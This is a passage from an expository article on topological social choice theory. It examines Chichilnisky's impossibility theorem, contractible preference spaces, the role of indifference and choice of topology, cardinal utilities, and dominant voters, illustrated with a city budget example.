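Weinberger also showed that some spaces with infinitely many cells are not contractible and yet have rules for any number of voters. Samaga describes them as products of rational Eilenberg–MacLane spaces. Each factor has holes in at most one dimension, and we use fractions instead of whole numbers to count how often something wraps around them. We can build one such factor from an endless row of tubes. The end of the first tube wraps twice around the start of the second, the end of the second wraps three times around the start of the third, and so on. A loop around the first tube is then twice a loop around the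 second and six times a loop around the third. Every loop is divisible by every n, so the contradiction disappears. It is hard to see what preferences the points of such a space could represent.

### Residents who all want more of both

Suppose every resident has a linear preference and none wants a cut to either budget. The arrows then lie on the arc from 0° to 90°, which is contractible. Ben's arrow is at 0°, Carla's is at 90°, and Ana's is at about 53°. The table shows four rules applied to their preferences.

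| Rule | City's arrow |
|---|---|
| Average of the angles | 47.7° |
| Normalised sum | 48.4° |
| Median angle | 53.1° |
| Largest angle | 90° |

All four rules are continuous, anonymous and unanimous on this arc. They also satisfy the Pareto condition, because the result always lies between the smallest and largest angles. The normalised sum is always defined here because arrows no more than 90° apart cannot cancel.

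Lauwers credits Nitzan with showing in 1976 that on this arc the median also satisfies Arrow's independence condition. With an odd number of residents, this holds because any proposed change pleases the residents on one side of some angle and displeases those on the other. The resident with the median angle therefore favours the change exactly when a majority does, and the cycles that can occur in majority voting in general cannot arise.

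The last row of the table shows how little the theorem guarantees. If one resident in a million cares only about roads and all the others care only about schools, the rule that picks the largest angle puts the city's arrow at 90°, where that resident wants it. The rule treats residents equally, since anyone with that preference would have had the same effect. But it favours one direction, and none of the theorem's conditions forbids that.

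Lauwers shows how such a bias can enter through the retraction. For Ben and Carla, the rule averages the tips of the two arrows, then pushes that point outward along a straight line from a base point until it reaches the arc. The result is 45° if the base point is the centre of the circle, 60° if it is halfway from the centre to the tip of Ben's arrow, and 84° if it is nine-tenths of the way. Each base point gives a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the unbiased one.

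Residents with curved preferences can have a rule too. In her 1986 paper, Chichilnisky considered preferences that all increase along a common curve from the worst policy to the best. In the square of city budgets, the curve can be the diagonal from nothing for either service to 100 million for each. A resident gives a policy a score of t if she considers it as good as spending t million on each service. The city ranks policies by their average score. This uses only ordinal information, because each score comes from the resident's own comparisons. The topology is a Sobolev topology, in which two preferences are close if their scores and the scores' rates of change differ little on average across the square.

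In a numerical example, Ana's preference stays the same, Ben values a dollar for schools nine times as much as a dollar for roads, and Carla does the reverse. Policy A gives $80 million to schools and $40 million to roads, and policy B gives $50 million to schools and $68 million to roads.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average | Average of t + t² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 57.1 | 76.0 | 44.0 | 59.0 | 3,718 |
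| Policy B | 60.3 | 51.8 | 66.2 | 59.4 | 3,626 |

The city prefers B when it labels the points of the diagonal by t, but the construction also allows other labels, such as t + t². With that label, the order of the points and each resident's ranking stay the same, and the rule still meets all three conditions, but the city prefers A.

A similar construction works for judgements about inequality. *Topological Aggregation of Inequality Preorders* (Le Breton, Trannoy and Uriarte, 1985) considers people who rank ways of dividing a fixed sum and agree that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, unless it merely swaps their places. They may still disagree about which of two divisions is more equal when no series of such transfers leads from one to the other. The paper uses a topology on the rankings to prove that a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule exists for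 combining them. It does not assume that preferences are smooth, because the Gini index, the best-known measure of inequality, has kinks.

They also remarked that infinitely many rules meet the conditions and that these rules rank the divisions differently, although each can be continuously deformed into any other. Chichilnisky had argued that such deformations support the approach because they turn every suitable rule into an average. But in a contractible space, any continuous map can be deformed into any other. The average can also be deformed into a dictatorship or into a rule that always returns the same preference, so the fact that a rule can be deformed into an average is no evidence that it is fair.

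### Leaving out one direction

A much weaker limit on preferences excludes only the direction due west, and this already makes the space contractible. Each remaining direction can be measured as an angle from due east, strictly between −180° and 180°, and averaging these angles gives a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule.

This rule does not help with measurement error. If Ben and Carla are both at 179°, the average is 179°. If the questionnaire misplaces Carla's arrow by 2°, it lies at −179°, just past the missing direction, and the average falls to 0°. The collective preference is now for more school funding, although both residents want to cut it. The rule is formally continuous, since a small enough error at any given profile changes the average only slightly, but the error it can tolerate shrinks to zero as an arrow approaches the missing direction.

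Every continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule on the circle without due west has this problem. Suppose one did not, so that for every tolerance in the result, a single level of accuracy in measuring residents' arrows was good enough everywhere. Then the results would approach a limit as the arrows approached due west. Assigning these limits to the profiles that include due west would extend the rule to the whole circle while keeping it continuous, anonymous and unanimous, which is impossible by Chichilnisky's theorem. So removing one direction satisfies the contractibility condition but does not provide the protection against measurement error that was the reason for requiring continuity.

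Removing a range of directions works better. If nobody's arrow lies within 10° of due west, an error of less than 20° cannot move anyone's arrow from one end of the remaining arc to the other. A change of 1° in Carla's arrow then moves the average for two voters by only half a degree. The average still violates the Pareto condition, because it is 0° when Ben's arrow is at 170° and Carla's is at −170°. Picking the largest angle would satisfy the condition, because the result is always some resident's own arrow, but the rule would be as biased as before.

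Heal read the missing point as a limited agreement not to move in that direction, which makes contractibility sound like a modest form of consensus. Chichilnisky went further in 1983 and called contractibility "topological" unanimity, because the whole space of preferences can be deformed into a single preference. Lauwers objected that such a deformation may be wild and that Heal's reading is hard to extend to an arbitrary contractible space, such as a spiral.

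Residents can disagree widely even when their preferences form a contractible space. Suppose the city also has a parks budget, so that linear preferences form a sphere, and that all residents' arrows lie on a thin line that winds 180 times around the sphere from the north pole to the south pole. Neighbouring turns are about 1° apart, and every direction is within a degree of the line, so residents can disagree almost as much as on the full sphere. Yet the line is contractible, because it can shrink along its own length to a point. One suitable rule averages the residents' positions along the line. If two residents near the equator have arrows 1° apart on neighbouring turns, their midpoint along the line is half a turn away, on the far side of the sphere, so the city does nearly the reverse of what both want.

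### Ideal points

The limits so far exclude some directions of change. Another approach lets each resident have an ideal budget anywhere in the square and prefer whichever of two policies is closer to it. Residents can then want change in any direction from the city's current policy. The space of preferences is the square itself, with the topology given by the ordinary distance between ideal points, and it is contractible because it is convex.

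As Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites note, the mean is a suitable rule on any convex set. If Ben's ideal is 20 million for schools and 80 million for roads, Carla's is 60 and 40, and Ana's is 70 and 30, then the city's ideal is 50 million for each. This rule also satisfies the Pareto condition, because the points closer to policy a than to policy b all lie on one side of a straight line. If every resident's ideal is on that side, the mean is too.

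A linear preference resembles an ideal point that is very far away. Let x be a policy, measured from the centre of the square, and let u be an arrow of length one. A resident whose ideal point lies at distance R in the direction u has the utility function −|x − Ru|²/2R, which equals

u·x − |x|²/2R − R/2.

The last term is the same for every policy, and the middle term shrinks towards zero as R grows, leaving u·x, the utility function of a resident with the linear preference u. If a resident's ideal point is 10,000 million from the centre, her arrows stay within half a degree of u everywhere in the square.

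Whether a change in preference counts as large or small depends on the choice of topology, as distant ideal points show. Suppose Ben's ideal is 10,000 million to the east of the centre and Carla's is 10,000 million to the west, so that their mean is the centre. If Carla's ideal moves to 9,000 million, the mean is 500 million to the east, and the city's preference is for as much spending on schools as possible. If it moves to 11,000 million, the city's preference is for as little as possible. The change in Carla's preference is large when measured by the distance between ideal points, and by that measure the rule is well behaved. But the change is tiny when measured by her arrows within the square, which turn by less than a tenth of a degree.

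A different averaging rule allows ideal points at any distance and even linear preferences. It represents an ideal point at distance R from the centre by a point in a disc of radius one, in the same direction and at distance R/(R + 100) from the disc's centre. It represents a linear preference by the point on the rim in its direction. The rule averages these points and converts the result back into a preference. If Ben has a linear preference at 0° and Carla has one at 179°, the city's ideal is about 50.9 million for roads and 50 million for schools. With Carla at 180° it is exactly 50 million for each, and with her at 181° it is about 49.1 million for roads and 50 million for schools. The city's ideal therefore moves only slightly over the two degrees in which the normalised sum jumped from north to south.

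This does not contradict Chichilnisky's theorem, because the social preference may now have its best policy inside the square, where it has no arrow. The rule is continuous under the topology of closed convergence, which is based on rankings instead of arrows. In this topology, each preference is the set of pairs (a, b) in which a is at least as good as b, and two preferences are close if each pair in either set lies near some pair in the other. According to Lauwers, Chichilnisky's 1982 theorem for social preferences with vanishing gradients uses a topology similar to her original one.

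Ideal points with circular indifference curves are a special case. In *Social choice and the closed convergence topology*, Chichilnisky (1991) proved that some much larger spaces of preferences are contractible. One consists of the strictly quasi-concave preferences, for which any mixture of two different but equally good policies is better than either. Such a preference has only one best policy in a convex choice space, because a mixture of two best policies would be better than both. Another consists of smooth preferences whose gradient is zero at a single point inside the choice space, the peak. These preferences need not be quasi-concave. Her proofs cover both the topology of closed convergence and the smooth topology of her earlier work, and she constructed a family of suitable rules. These rules do not extend to the whole space of preferences, which is not contractible.

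Lauwers describes a general way to obtain rules for spaces of this kind. If there is a continuous way to choose one utility function for each preference, and a suitable rule for combining these functions, the city can combine its residents' functions and use the resulting ranking. Each resident's function depends only on their ranking, so the method does not compare strength of feeling between people. But different choices of utility function can lead to different social rankings, as with the scores on the diagonal.

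### Checking whether a space is contractible

Small changes in the definition of a preference space can change whether a rule exists. In her 1986 paper, Chichilnisky also considered smooth preferences on a ball whose best and worst policies both lie on the surface. Unlike the preferences with a single interior peak, these do not form a contractible space. Each has one worst policy, and each point of the surface is the worst policy for exactly one linear preference. If a rule existed for all these preferences, we could apply it to linear preferences alone and take the worst policy of the result, which would give a rule on the sphere, where none exists.

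Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites complain that the theorem only replaces one hard problem with another, deciding whether a space is contractible. They add that the condition has no intuitive interpretation and that some natural spaces are not CW complexes.

They offer a simpler test for bounded sets of alternatives defined by a list of equations. Suppose residents must choose a site on the surface of a globe at a fixed height above its lowest point. At most heights the possible sites form a circle, and no suitable rule exists. At the greatest height there is only one site, so the problem is trivial. They show that, under some technical conditions, a rule exists only if each equation sets its quantity to the largest or smallest value that the other equations allow. For almost all equations, this condition is also sufficient. It is easy to check but rarely holds by accident, so if the values are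 set in some other way, by nature or by chance, there will almost certainly be no rule.

A city that cannot limit its residents' preferences could use several continuous rules, each for some of the profiles. In *Higher Social Choice*, Macías-Virgós, Pereira-Sáez and Simón-García (2025) study the smallest number of rules needed to cover every profile if each voter must also be able to move gradually to the compromise. For two voters with linear preferences on two issues, three rules are enough. The city uses the normalised sum of the two voters' arrows unless they are exactly opposite. If they are, it takes the arrow that points north of the east–west line, or the one that points east if both lie on that line. All preferences are then admissible, but the city's arrow still jumps when a small error moves a profile from one rule to another.

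## The view that the impossibility comes from excluding indifference

If Ben wants more money for schools, Carla wants less, and neither cares about roads, their wishes cancel out. It seems natural to conclude that the city as a whole has no preference between any two budgets. Chichilnisky's original model and Fang's finite one both exclude total indifference, so a rule must return an arrow even where the voters' arrows cancel. Some authors have concluded that the impossibility comes from how the model treats indifference and has little to do with the task of combining preferences.

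Proponents of this view enlarge the set of possible results instead of limiting what residents may want. They add 0, which stands for total indifference, and define the normalised sum to be 0 whenever the arrows cancel. This extended sum gives a result at every profile, and it is anonymous and unanimous. Whether it is continuous where the arrows cancel depends on which preferences count as close to total indifference.

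### Indifference as an isolated point

In 1982 Chichilnisky extended her theorem to social preferences whose gradient can be zero. According to Lauwers, it can be zero on any set of policies of measure zero, such as a point or a curve in the square. Huang's version of the proof also allows total indifference.

As in the original theorem, we apply the rule to linear preferences and look only at the city's arrow at one chosen policy. The arrow now has length one or zero, so the possible results are the points of the circle and its centre. Under the ordinary measure of distance, the centre is at distance 1 from every point of the circle, so total indifference is an isolated point.

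The residents' arrows can turn gradually from any profile to any other. Under a continuous rule the result must also change gradually, so it can never jump from the circle to the centre. The rule therefore returns either an arrow at every profile or total indifference at every profile. Constant indifference violates unanimity, because residents who all point to 45° must get 45°. So the rule always returns an arrow, and by the original theorem no such rule is continuous, anonymous and unanimous.

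The extended sum fails this test at the profile where Ben and Carla are exactly opposed. When Carla is at 179.999°, the city's arrow still has length one, and it is no closer to total indifference than when she agreed with Ben.

Huang found a fault in the measure of closeness that Chichilnisky had used for vanishing gradients. To decide whether a sequence of preferences converges, her formula leaves out every policy at which any member of the sequence has a zero gradient. Suppose the first member is total indifference. Its gradient is zero everywhere, so no policies remain to compare, and the sequence counts as converging to every preference. If we delete that first member, the sequence may no longer converge. In a topology, convergence depends only on how a sequence eventually behaves, so the formula does not define a topology.

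He repairs this by comparing arrows at every policy and treating a vanishing gradient as an arrow of length zero. The proof then works, but preferences that look almost the same can be far apart. The distance between two preferences is at least 1 whenever their gradients vanish at different policies. If two residents have ideal budgets that differ by one dollar, their arrows point in opposite directions at a budget between the two ideals, so the distance between their preferences is 2, the largest possible. A topology that places these two residents so far apart is a poor guide to whether a slight collective preference is close to indifference.

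### A topology in which opposed voters cancel

Le Breton and Uriarte (1990), in *On the Robustness of the Impossibility Result in the Topological Approach*, observed that Chichilnisky's result depends essentially on the choice of topology. One of their examples, described by Lauwers, keeps the ordinary notion of closeness between arrows but makes the whole space the only neighbourhood of total indifference. A neighbourhood of a point is a set that contains everything sufficiently close to it, so in this topology every preference counts as arbitrarily close to total indifference.

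No distance produces this topology, so we need the general definition of continuity. A rule is continuous at a profile if, for every neighbourhood of the result, small enough changes in the profile keep the result inside that neighbourhood. The extended sum passes at every profile:

- If the arrows do not cancel, their total has some positive length. Small enough changes in the arrows keep the total away from zero and turn it only slightly.
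- If the arrows cancel, the result is total indifference, whose only neighbourhood is the whole space. No change can take the result outside it.

So the extended sum is continuous, anonymous and unanimous. The earlier proof on the square of profiles fails here because it pulls the corner of a path across the line where Ben and Carla are opposed. On that line the city now has no arrow, so there is no longer a whole number of turns to count.

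Jones, Zhang and Simpson (2003) used this approach to obtain a possibility result in *Aggregation of utility and social choice*. In their model, residents have linear preferences, and society may have a linear preference or be totally indifferent. Greenfield and Zhang (2018) write in *Null preference and the resolution of the topological social choice paradox* that Le Breton and Uriarte had considered the same topology but rejected it.

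Greenfield and Zhang extended the result from spheres to other spaces with holes. They add total indifference to a non-contractible space of social preferences and obtain a contractible one. In their construction, society is indifferent exactly when the voters are tied. If the voters' preferences form a sphere, the ties have measure zero. For example, if Ben's and Carla's arrows are equally likely to point in any direction, the chance of an exact tie is zero.

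In this topology, adding the single point of total indifference fills the hole in the circle, whereas a disc needs a whole interior to do so. The enlarged space can be shrunk to a point by leaving every arrow where it is until the last instant, then turning them all into total indifference at once. This deformation counts as continuous because every arrow was already arbitrarily close to total indifference. It works for any space with such a point added, whatever its shape, so contractibility in this sense gives no information about how far residents agree.

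### Huang's two steps

Huang extended the possibility result from linear preferences to continuous preferences in general, including those with curved indifference curves and ideal points. He also gave a reason why total indifference might be close to every other preference. He divided an aggregation rule into two steps:

profile → social utility function → social ranking.

He called the map in the first step U and the map in the second step π. Only U combines different people's preferences. The map π takes a utility function and keeps only the order in which it ranks policies.

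To construct U, Huang turns each resident's ranking into scores. A policy's score is the share of the choice space that the resident considers worse. Ben wants only more money for schools, so he gives a policy with $70 million for schools a score of 0.7, whatever it spends on roads. Carla, at 180°, gives it 0.3. The city's utility for a policy is the average of the residents' scores. (Huang also adds 1 to every score, which makes no difference to the ranking.)

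Some residents, such as those who care only whether a threshold is met, rank a whole region of policies equally. Suppose a resident considers all school budgets below about $60 million equally inadequate. A budget of exactly $60 million would score about 0.6 if her threshold were slightly below that amount and 0 if it were slightly above. Huang prevents this jump by leaving such regions out of the count.

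He proved that U is continuous, where two utility functions are close if their values differ little at every policy. U is also anonymous, satisfies the Pareto condition, and, like the average of scores along the diagonal, uses only ordinal information.

The table compares two policies that both give schools $50 million. Policy A gives roads $80 million, and policy B gives them $20 million. Ben stays at 0°.

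| Carla's arrow | City's utility for A | City's utility for B | City's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179° | 0.5026 | 0.4974 | A above B |
| 180° | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | Tie |
| 181° | 0.4974 | 0.5026 | B above A |

The utilities change by about half a percentage point over these two degrees, and smaller turns would change them even less, but the ranking still reverses. In Huang's terms, π jumps even though U is continuous.

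His simplest example of the jump in π has one issue, with policies x from 0 to 1. It uses the utility functions x, x/2, x/3 and so on. The function x/n is at most 1/n, so the sequence tends to the function that is 0 everywhere, which represents total indifference. But every function in the sequence ranks larger values of x above smaller ones, so the ranking is the same for every n and changes to total indifference only in the limit.

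As Carla's arrow approaches 180°, the city's utility function gradually flattens. Its ranking continues to favour roads until the arrow reaches 180°, because a ranking doesn't record how strong a preference is.

Huang concluded that the discontinuity has nothing to do with social aggregation itself, since it appears only after aggregation is complete. He is right about where the jump occurs, but a city that has to choose between A and B needs a ranking, and the clerks with their inaccurate questionnaire still cannot tell which policy to adopt.

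A defender of Huang could reply that a mistake hardly matters because the city's utilities for A and B differ by only 0.005, but this assumes that the average score measures how much the residents gain or lose. Ben's score for an option is the share of the square that he ranks below it, and nothing in the model makes a share of 0.1 worth the same to him as to Carla. Treating the small difference as a small loss therefore requires comparing strength of feeling between people, which the ordinal framework was supposed to avoid.

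Huang also considered rules that choose policies directly by selecting every policy with the highest social utility. He proved that such a rule can be continuous in a weak sense, which means that if profiles approach a limit and the policies chosen at them also approach a limit, the limiting policy is among those chosen at the limiting profile. With Carla's arrow at 179°, the best policies all give $100 million to roads, and at 181° they all give roads nothing. At 180° every policy is equally good, so both extremes are among the best and the condition holds. But a tiny error in Carla's arrow can still change the road budget by $100 million.

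### How little continuity then requires

Any topology that makes π continuous must place every ranking that has a utility function arbitrarily close to total indifference. Huang's example shows this for the ranking "more is better". The functions (1 + 1/n)x also represent this ranking, but they tend to x instead of 0, so if π were continuous, the unchanging ranking would have to converge both to itself and to total indifference. The same argument applies to every ranking that has a utility function f, because f/n represents the same ranking and tends to 0.

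Mathematicians usually prefer Hausdorff spaces, in which any two different points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, so a sequence has at most one limit. Le Breton and Uriarte's topology is not Hausdorff, and neither is the "zero-order topology" that Huang proposed for social preferences. Roughly, a sequence of rankings converges to a limit if every strict preference in the limit holds from some point in the sequence onward. Total indifference contains no strict preferences, so every sequence converges to it.

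*Existence Theorems of Continuous Social Aggregation for Infinite Discrete Alternatives* (Chen and Huang, 2017) presents a simpler version of Huang's two steps, for an infinite list of separate options, to clarify Huang's disagreement with Chichilnisky. In one of the paper's sequences of rankings, the two lowest options change places at every step while the rest of the ranking stays the same. Under the paper's topology for social preferences, this sequence converges to a ranking in which the two options are tied. For example, a city's rankings would count as converging even if the city reversed its preference between its two lowest-ranked projects every year forever, as long as the rest of the ranking stayed the same.

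Lauwers reports that, according to Le Breton and Uriarte, Chichilnisky's own topology for vanishing gradients is not Hausdorff either. This is a fair criticism of her 1982 formulation, but it does not rescue the possibility result, because the impossibility also holds under Huang's repaired distance, which gives a Hausdorff space.

Since every result is close to total indifference, a rule that returns total indifference at a profile is continuous there. Suppose the city uses the normalised sum when some change in policy would please every resident, and is totally indifferent otherwise. This rule is anonymous and unanimous, and it satisfies the Pareto condition. It is also continuous, because a change that pleases everyone still does so after a small enough movement of their arrows. But suppose two residents out of a million are at 120° and 240° and all the others are at 0°. No change pleases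 all of them, so the city is totally indifferent. A large electorate would almost always be in this position.

Continuity still rules out some voting rules in this topology. Where the result is an arrow, nearby profiles must give nearby arrows, so the average of angles remains discontinuous. But continuity gives no protection against measurement error near a tie, where that protection mattered most to the original argument.

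Huang offered two arguments for using a different topology for social preferences than for individual ones. The first is that people may not notice their own very weak preferences. A resident who has just begun to care slightly about schools will probably still report that she is indifferent. Her report changes only once she cares enough to notice, so for individuals it makes sense to keep indifference apart from other preferences. Huang suggested that a system for combining preferences could be much more sensitive than a person. But near a tie, small errors in the residents' reports decide which way the total points, however precisely the city calculates it.

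His other argument does not rely on strength of feeling. Suppose the city ranks its current school budget of $50 million lowest. Cuts and increases are both improvements, but an increase of $50 million is only as good as a cut of $500,000. If the equivalent cut shrinks to $5,000 and then to $50, all budgets above $50 million come closer to being equally good. Here dollars measure how slight the preference is, so no one has to assign utilities.

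This is a good reason to say that a ranking can approach indifference over part of the choice space. However, the rankings in the example change as the equivalent cut shrinks, whereas the city's ranking settles on "more for roads" as Ben and Carla approach exact opposition. The example gives no reason to count that fixed ranking as approaching total indifference. Huang himself left open whether the zero-order topology is a good model, because one sequence can have several limits.

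### The replies of 1990 and 1991

The early replies to Le Breton and Uriarte dealt mainly with their two positive results, which use the topology of closed convergence. This topology treats each preference as a set of pairs of policies. The extended sum still jumps under it when voters are opposed. As Carla's arrow approaches 180°, the set of pairs for the sum approaches the set for "more for roads". At 180° the sum becomes total indifference, whose set contains every pair, including many that are far from any pair in the "more for roads" set. According to Lauwers, one case in which a rule does exist under closed convergence is that of strictly quasi-concave preferences.

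Baigent and Huang (P. Huang, not the author of the 2009 paper) replied that neither side had justified its topology. They said Le Breton and Uriarte had defended closed convergence by pointing to its popularity in general equilibrium theory, the study of how markets for all goods balance at once. Baigent and Huang answered that "vices are popular, as well as virtues", and looked for a better defence.

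They found one in consumer behaviour. Closed convergence is the weakest Hausdorff topology under which a small change in a consumer's preferences cannot lead her to buy something far from everything she would have considered best before. On this view, people who would make similar purchases from every possible budget have similar preferences. Closeness of preferences is then defined by closeness of purchases, which is easier to judge.

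Baigent and Huang doubted that the argument carries over to voting. The preferences in social choice theory may be judgements about how well society would fare under each policy, and no individual chooses between whole societies as she chooses between goods. They thought Chichilnisky's topologies were no better supported. Smoothness helps economists study the stability of markets, but Baigent and Huang could think of no problem in social choice that requires it. They argued that if one topology were the natural measure of closeness between preferences, someone would presumably have found axioms that single it out, since social choice theorists rely so heavily on axioms.

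Chichilnisky answered both papers in 1991. She called one of Le Breton and Uriarte's examples erroneous and argued that a rule was possible because the preferences involved had a single peak, which makes their space contractible under her smooth topology too. Against Baigent and Huang, she defended continuous models of social choice over discrete ones. According to Lauwers, she argued on practical grounds that social choice theory gains from closer links with the rest of economics, and that economists should use topology if it helps to make those links.

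Her answer accounts well for the results that use closed convergence. It does not settle whether the extended sum should count as continuous, because that rule accepts every linear preference and its continuity depends entirely on the topology near total indifference. Baigent and Huang's criticism does apply to that rule. Someone who places every preference next to total indifference needs a reason drawn from voting, beyond wanting the rule to be continuous.

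### Whether strength of preference helps

It may be better to keep information about strength of preference throughout, since the city's utilities change smoothly and only its ranking jumps. If residents report utility functions and the city returns their average, the rule is continuous, anonymous and unanimous. With Ben at 0° and Carla near 180°, the average becomes nearly flat and then tilts slightly the other way.

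But the average depends on the units residents use. Suppose the city must choose between a school, a road and a park. Ben gives them utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and Carla gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Each option averages 0.5. If Ben multiplies his numbers by ten, the averages become 5, 2.75 and 0.5, and the city ranks the options as he does. His new numbers may represent the same attitudes as the old ones, so the city needs a way to put different people's utilities on a common scale.

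Chichilnisky (1983), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, asked what happens if the city keeps strength of preference but ignores the choice of units. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent a person's preferences between lotteries. If a resident gives the school 1, the road 0.7 and the park 0, she considers the road as good as a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the school and a 30 per cent chance of the park. The only changes to these numbers that leave her preferences between lotteries the same are adding a constant to all three, multiplying all three by the same positive number, or doing both.

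To remove the arbitrary units, Chichilnisky subtracts a resident's lowest utility from all of their utilities and then divides the results by the largest one. The worst option then has utility 0 and the best has 1. The numbers in between still show strength of preference, since a road at 0.7 is closer in value to the school than a road at 0.2 is. The exception is a resident who is indifferent between all options, because all of their utilities become 0.

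With three options, the utilities other than total indifference form a closed loop. Suppose the school is best and the park worst. As the road's utility rises from 0 to 1, the list of utilities moves along a line segment from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0). Each of the six ways to choose a best and a worst option gives one such segment. In three-dimensional space, the six segments join end to end to form a hexagon, which is topologically a circle.

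Total indifference is the point (0, 0, 0), which is at least 1 away from every point of the hexagon, so the argument from the 1982 theorem applies again. A continuous and unanimous rule cannot reach total indifference from any profile on the hexagon, and no continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule exists on the hexagon alone. Chichilnisky proved the impossibility for any finite number of options that is three or more.

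The jump appears when Carla's utility for the road changes slightly while Ben's utilities for the school, the road and the park stay at 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Carla's utilities | Average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.51, 1 | 0.5, 0.505, 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 0.50, 1 | 0.5, 0.500, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0.49, 1 | 0.5, 0.495, 0.5 | 1, 0, 1 |

The averages barely differ, but rescaling moves the road from best to worst. The averages change continuously, so Huang's division into two steps also works here. The jump again comes only from the step that discards the scale of the social utility.

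Recording the relative strength of each person's own preferences is therefore not enough to avoid the impossibility. The city must also let the size of the differences in the result matter, so that an average of 0.5, 0.505, 0.5 counts as a weak preference for the road. This interpretation requires the city to treat the gap between Ben's worst and best options as equal to the gap between Carla's. Chichilnisky noted that giving everyone the same lowest and highest utility can be considered a weak comparison between people.

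For an infinite list of options, she found that the space of normalised utilities other than total indifference is contractible, and she constructed rules that meet all three conditions. But each is the limit of a sequence of rules that cover finitely many options and violate unanimity. A city with a long but finite list of projects could not rely on these rules.

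## The view that the result does not depend on smoothness

Arrow's theorem establishes an impossibility even in elections with three candidates, where one ranking cannot change gradually into another. Since 1993, several authors have proved it with the tools used for Chichilnisky's theorem. Their work supports the view that both results come not from continuity but from the shape of the set of preferences, which closes on itself like a circle even when nothing in the model is smooth.

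### The Pareto condition without anonymity

The shape of the circle also restricts rules that treat voters unequally. The degree-sum formula holds for every continuous rule, so we can drop anonymity and require the Pareto condition instead. Lauwers shows that under that condition exactly one voter has degree 1 and the others have degree 0.

Suppose every resident's arrow except Carla's is at 0°. When hers is at 179°, the Pareto condition keeps the city's arrow between 0° and 179°. When hers is at 181°, the condition keeps the city's arrow between 181° and 360°. By continuity, when hers is at 180°, the city's arrow must be both between 0° and 180° and between 180° and 360°, so it is at either 0° or 180°.

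- If it is 180°, Carla gets her way against everyone else. The city's arrow is then never the exact opposite of hers at any point in her turn, so it goes round with hers and her degree is 1.
- If it is 0°, the city's arrow never reaches 180° during her turn. It cannot go all the way round, so her degree is 0.

The Pareto condition implies unanimity, so the degrees add up to 1 and exactly one resident has degree 1. In a city of a million, this resident prevails even when the other 999,999 all want the exact opposite. Lauwers credits Chichilnisky and Mehta with stating the result as a conflict between the Pareto condition and a "no-veto" condition, under which a lone voter never prevails in this way. *Topological theories of social choice* (Baigent 2010) lists the conflict among the main results of the field.

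The proof of Chichilnisky's theorem showed that a voter whose degree is not zero can obtain any result by reporting a suitable arrow. Lauwers calls such a voter a manipulator. Under the Pareto condition there is only one manipulator, because a voter of degree 0 cannot obtain 180° when everyone else is at 0°. Unanimity alone allows several. For example, under the rule that adds Ben's and Carla's angles and subtracts Dan's, all three are manipulators.

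### How much power the special voter has

Chichilnisky described these rules as topologically equivalent to dictatorship. We can deform a rule F into a dictatorship if a family of rules, changing continuously as a number t goes from 0 to 1, starts with F and ends with the rule that returns one voter's arrow.

In the weighted sum with Ben as first voter, for example, the city's arrow is at 22.5° when Ben's is at 0° and Carla's is at 90°. Turning the city's arrow a fraction t of the way back to Ben's gives 11.25° when t is one half and 0° when t is 1. This works at every profile because the city's arrow is never opposite Ben's, so one direction back is always shorter than the other.

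Chichilnisky proved in 1982 that such a deformation exists for every continuous Pareto rule that meets one further condition. The condition is that if the city's arrow is the exact opposite of Carla's, and everyone else then adopts the city's arrow, the city must not switch to Carla's. According to Lauwers, Koshevoy showed in 1997 that this condition is unnecessary on the circle. Yuliy Baryshnikov found a continuous Pareto rule for three issues and four voters that cannot be deformed into a dictatorship without violating the Pareto condition on the way.

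In *Informational geometry of social choice*, Saari (1997) objected to reading these theorems as proofs of dictatorship. He called the special voter "dominant" and illustrated the idea with people choosing a picnic spot on the shore of a lake. The dominant person picks a spot, and then someone else may move it a little, perhaps out of the sun.

Saari's argument uses the square of profiles, with Ben's angle on the horizontal axis and Carla's on the vertical. If Carla is a dictator, the profiles that lead to a given result form a horizontal line. Each line crosses the diagonal once, because of unanimity. If we bend the lines so that each still crosses the diagonal once, they describe a rule that we can deform into Carla's dictatorship. But the bent lines may be almost vertical near the diagonal, where Ben has more say than Carla.

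The dominant voter can have even less influence than Saari's picture suggests. For example, a rule could have the city adopt Carla's arrow whenever it is within 170° of Ben's. Beyond 170°, the city's arrow swings back towards Ben's by 17° for every further degree, and reaches it when Carla's arrow is opposite Ben's. This rule is continuous and satisfies the Pareto condition. Ben has degree 1 and Carla has degree 0. Yet if their arrows are equally likely to point in any direction, the city adopts Carla's arrow 17 times out of 18.

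Saari is right that Ben is not a dictator in the ordinary sense, but Ben can obtain any result he wants if he knows Carla's arrow. Suppose he wants 0° and Carla's arrow is at 90°. If he reports his true preference, the city's arrow is at 90°. If he reports 275°, the angle between the two arrows is 175°, and the city's arrow lies 85° from his reported arrow towards hers, at 0°. This requires precise information, because if Carla's arrow is 1° away from where he thinks it is, the result misses his target by 17°.

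Under this rule, the result can also move away from one voter when the other comes closer to his view. If Ben is at 0° and Carla's arrow turns from 180° to 170°, the city's arrow moves from 0° to 170°. According to Lauwers, MacIntyre (1998) ruled out such reversals by requiring that when one voter's arrow moves closer to another's, the result must not get worse for the other voter. For two voters and two issues, the only continuous Pareto rules that meet this requirement are real dictatorships. A dominant voter can therefore have little influence, but only under rules that sometimes give him a worse result when the other voter moves closer to his view.

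Saari also proved, assuming only continuity, that when the number of issues is odd and at least three, at most one voter has a nonzero degree. On the circle, by contrast, adding Ben's and Carla's angles gives both voters degree 1. The proof uses cohomology, which describes a space by algebraic objects that can be added and multiplied. A continuous rule preserves products. If two voters have degrees k and l, comparing products on the sphere with products on the space of profiles gives 2kl = 0, so k or l is zero. When the number of issues is even, the two kl terms have opposite signs and cancel, so the equation does not restrict k or l.

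Saari described the other voters as essentially non-participants. This goes too far, because by his own account of dominance a voter of degree 0 may decide the result in most profiles.

### Twins and abstainers

*Topological Aggregation, the Twin Paradox and the No Show Paradox* (Chèze, 2018) replaced the Pareto condition, unanimity and anonymity with two conditions on how a rule responds to support.

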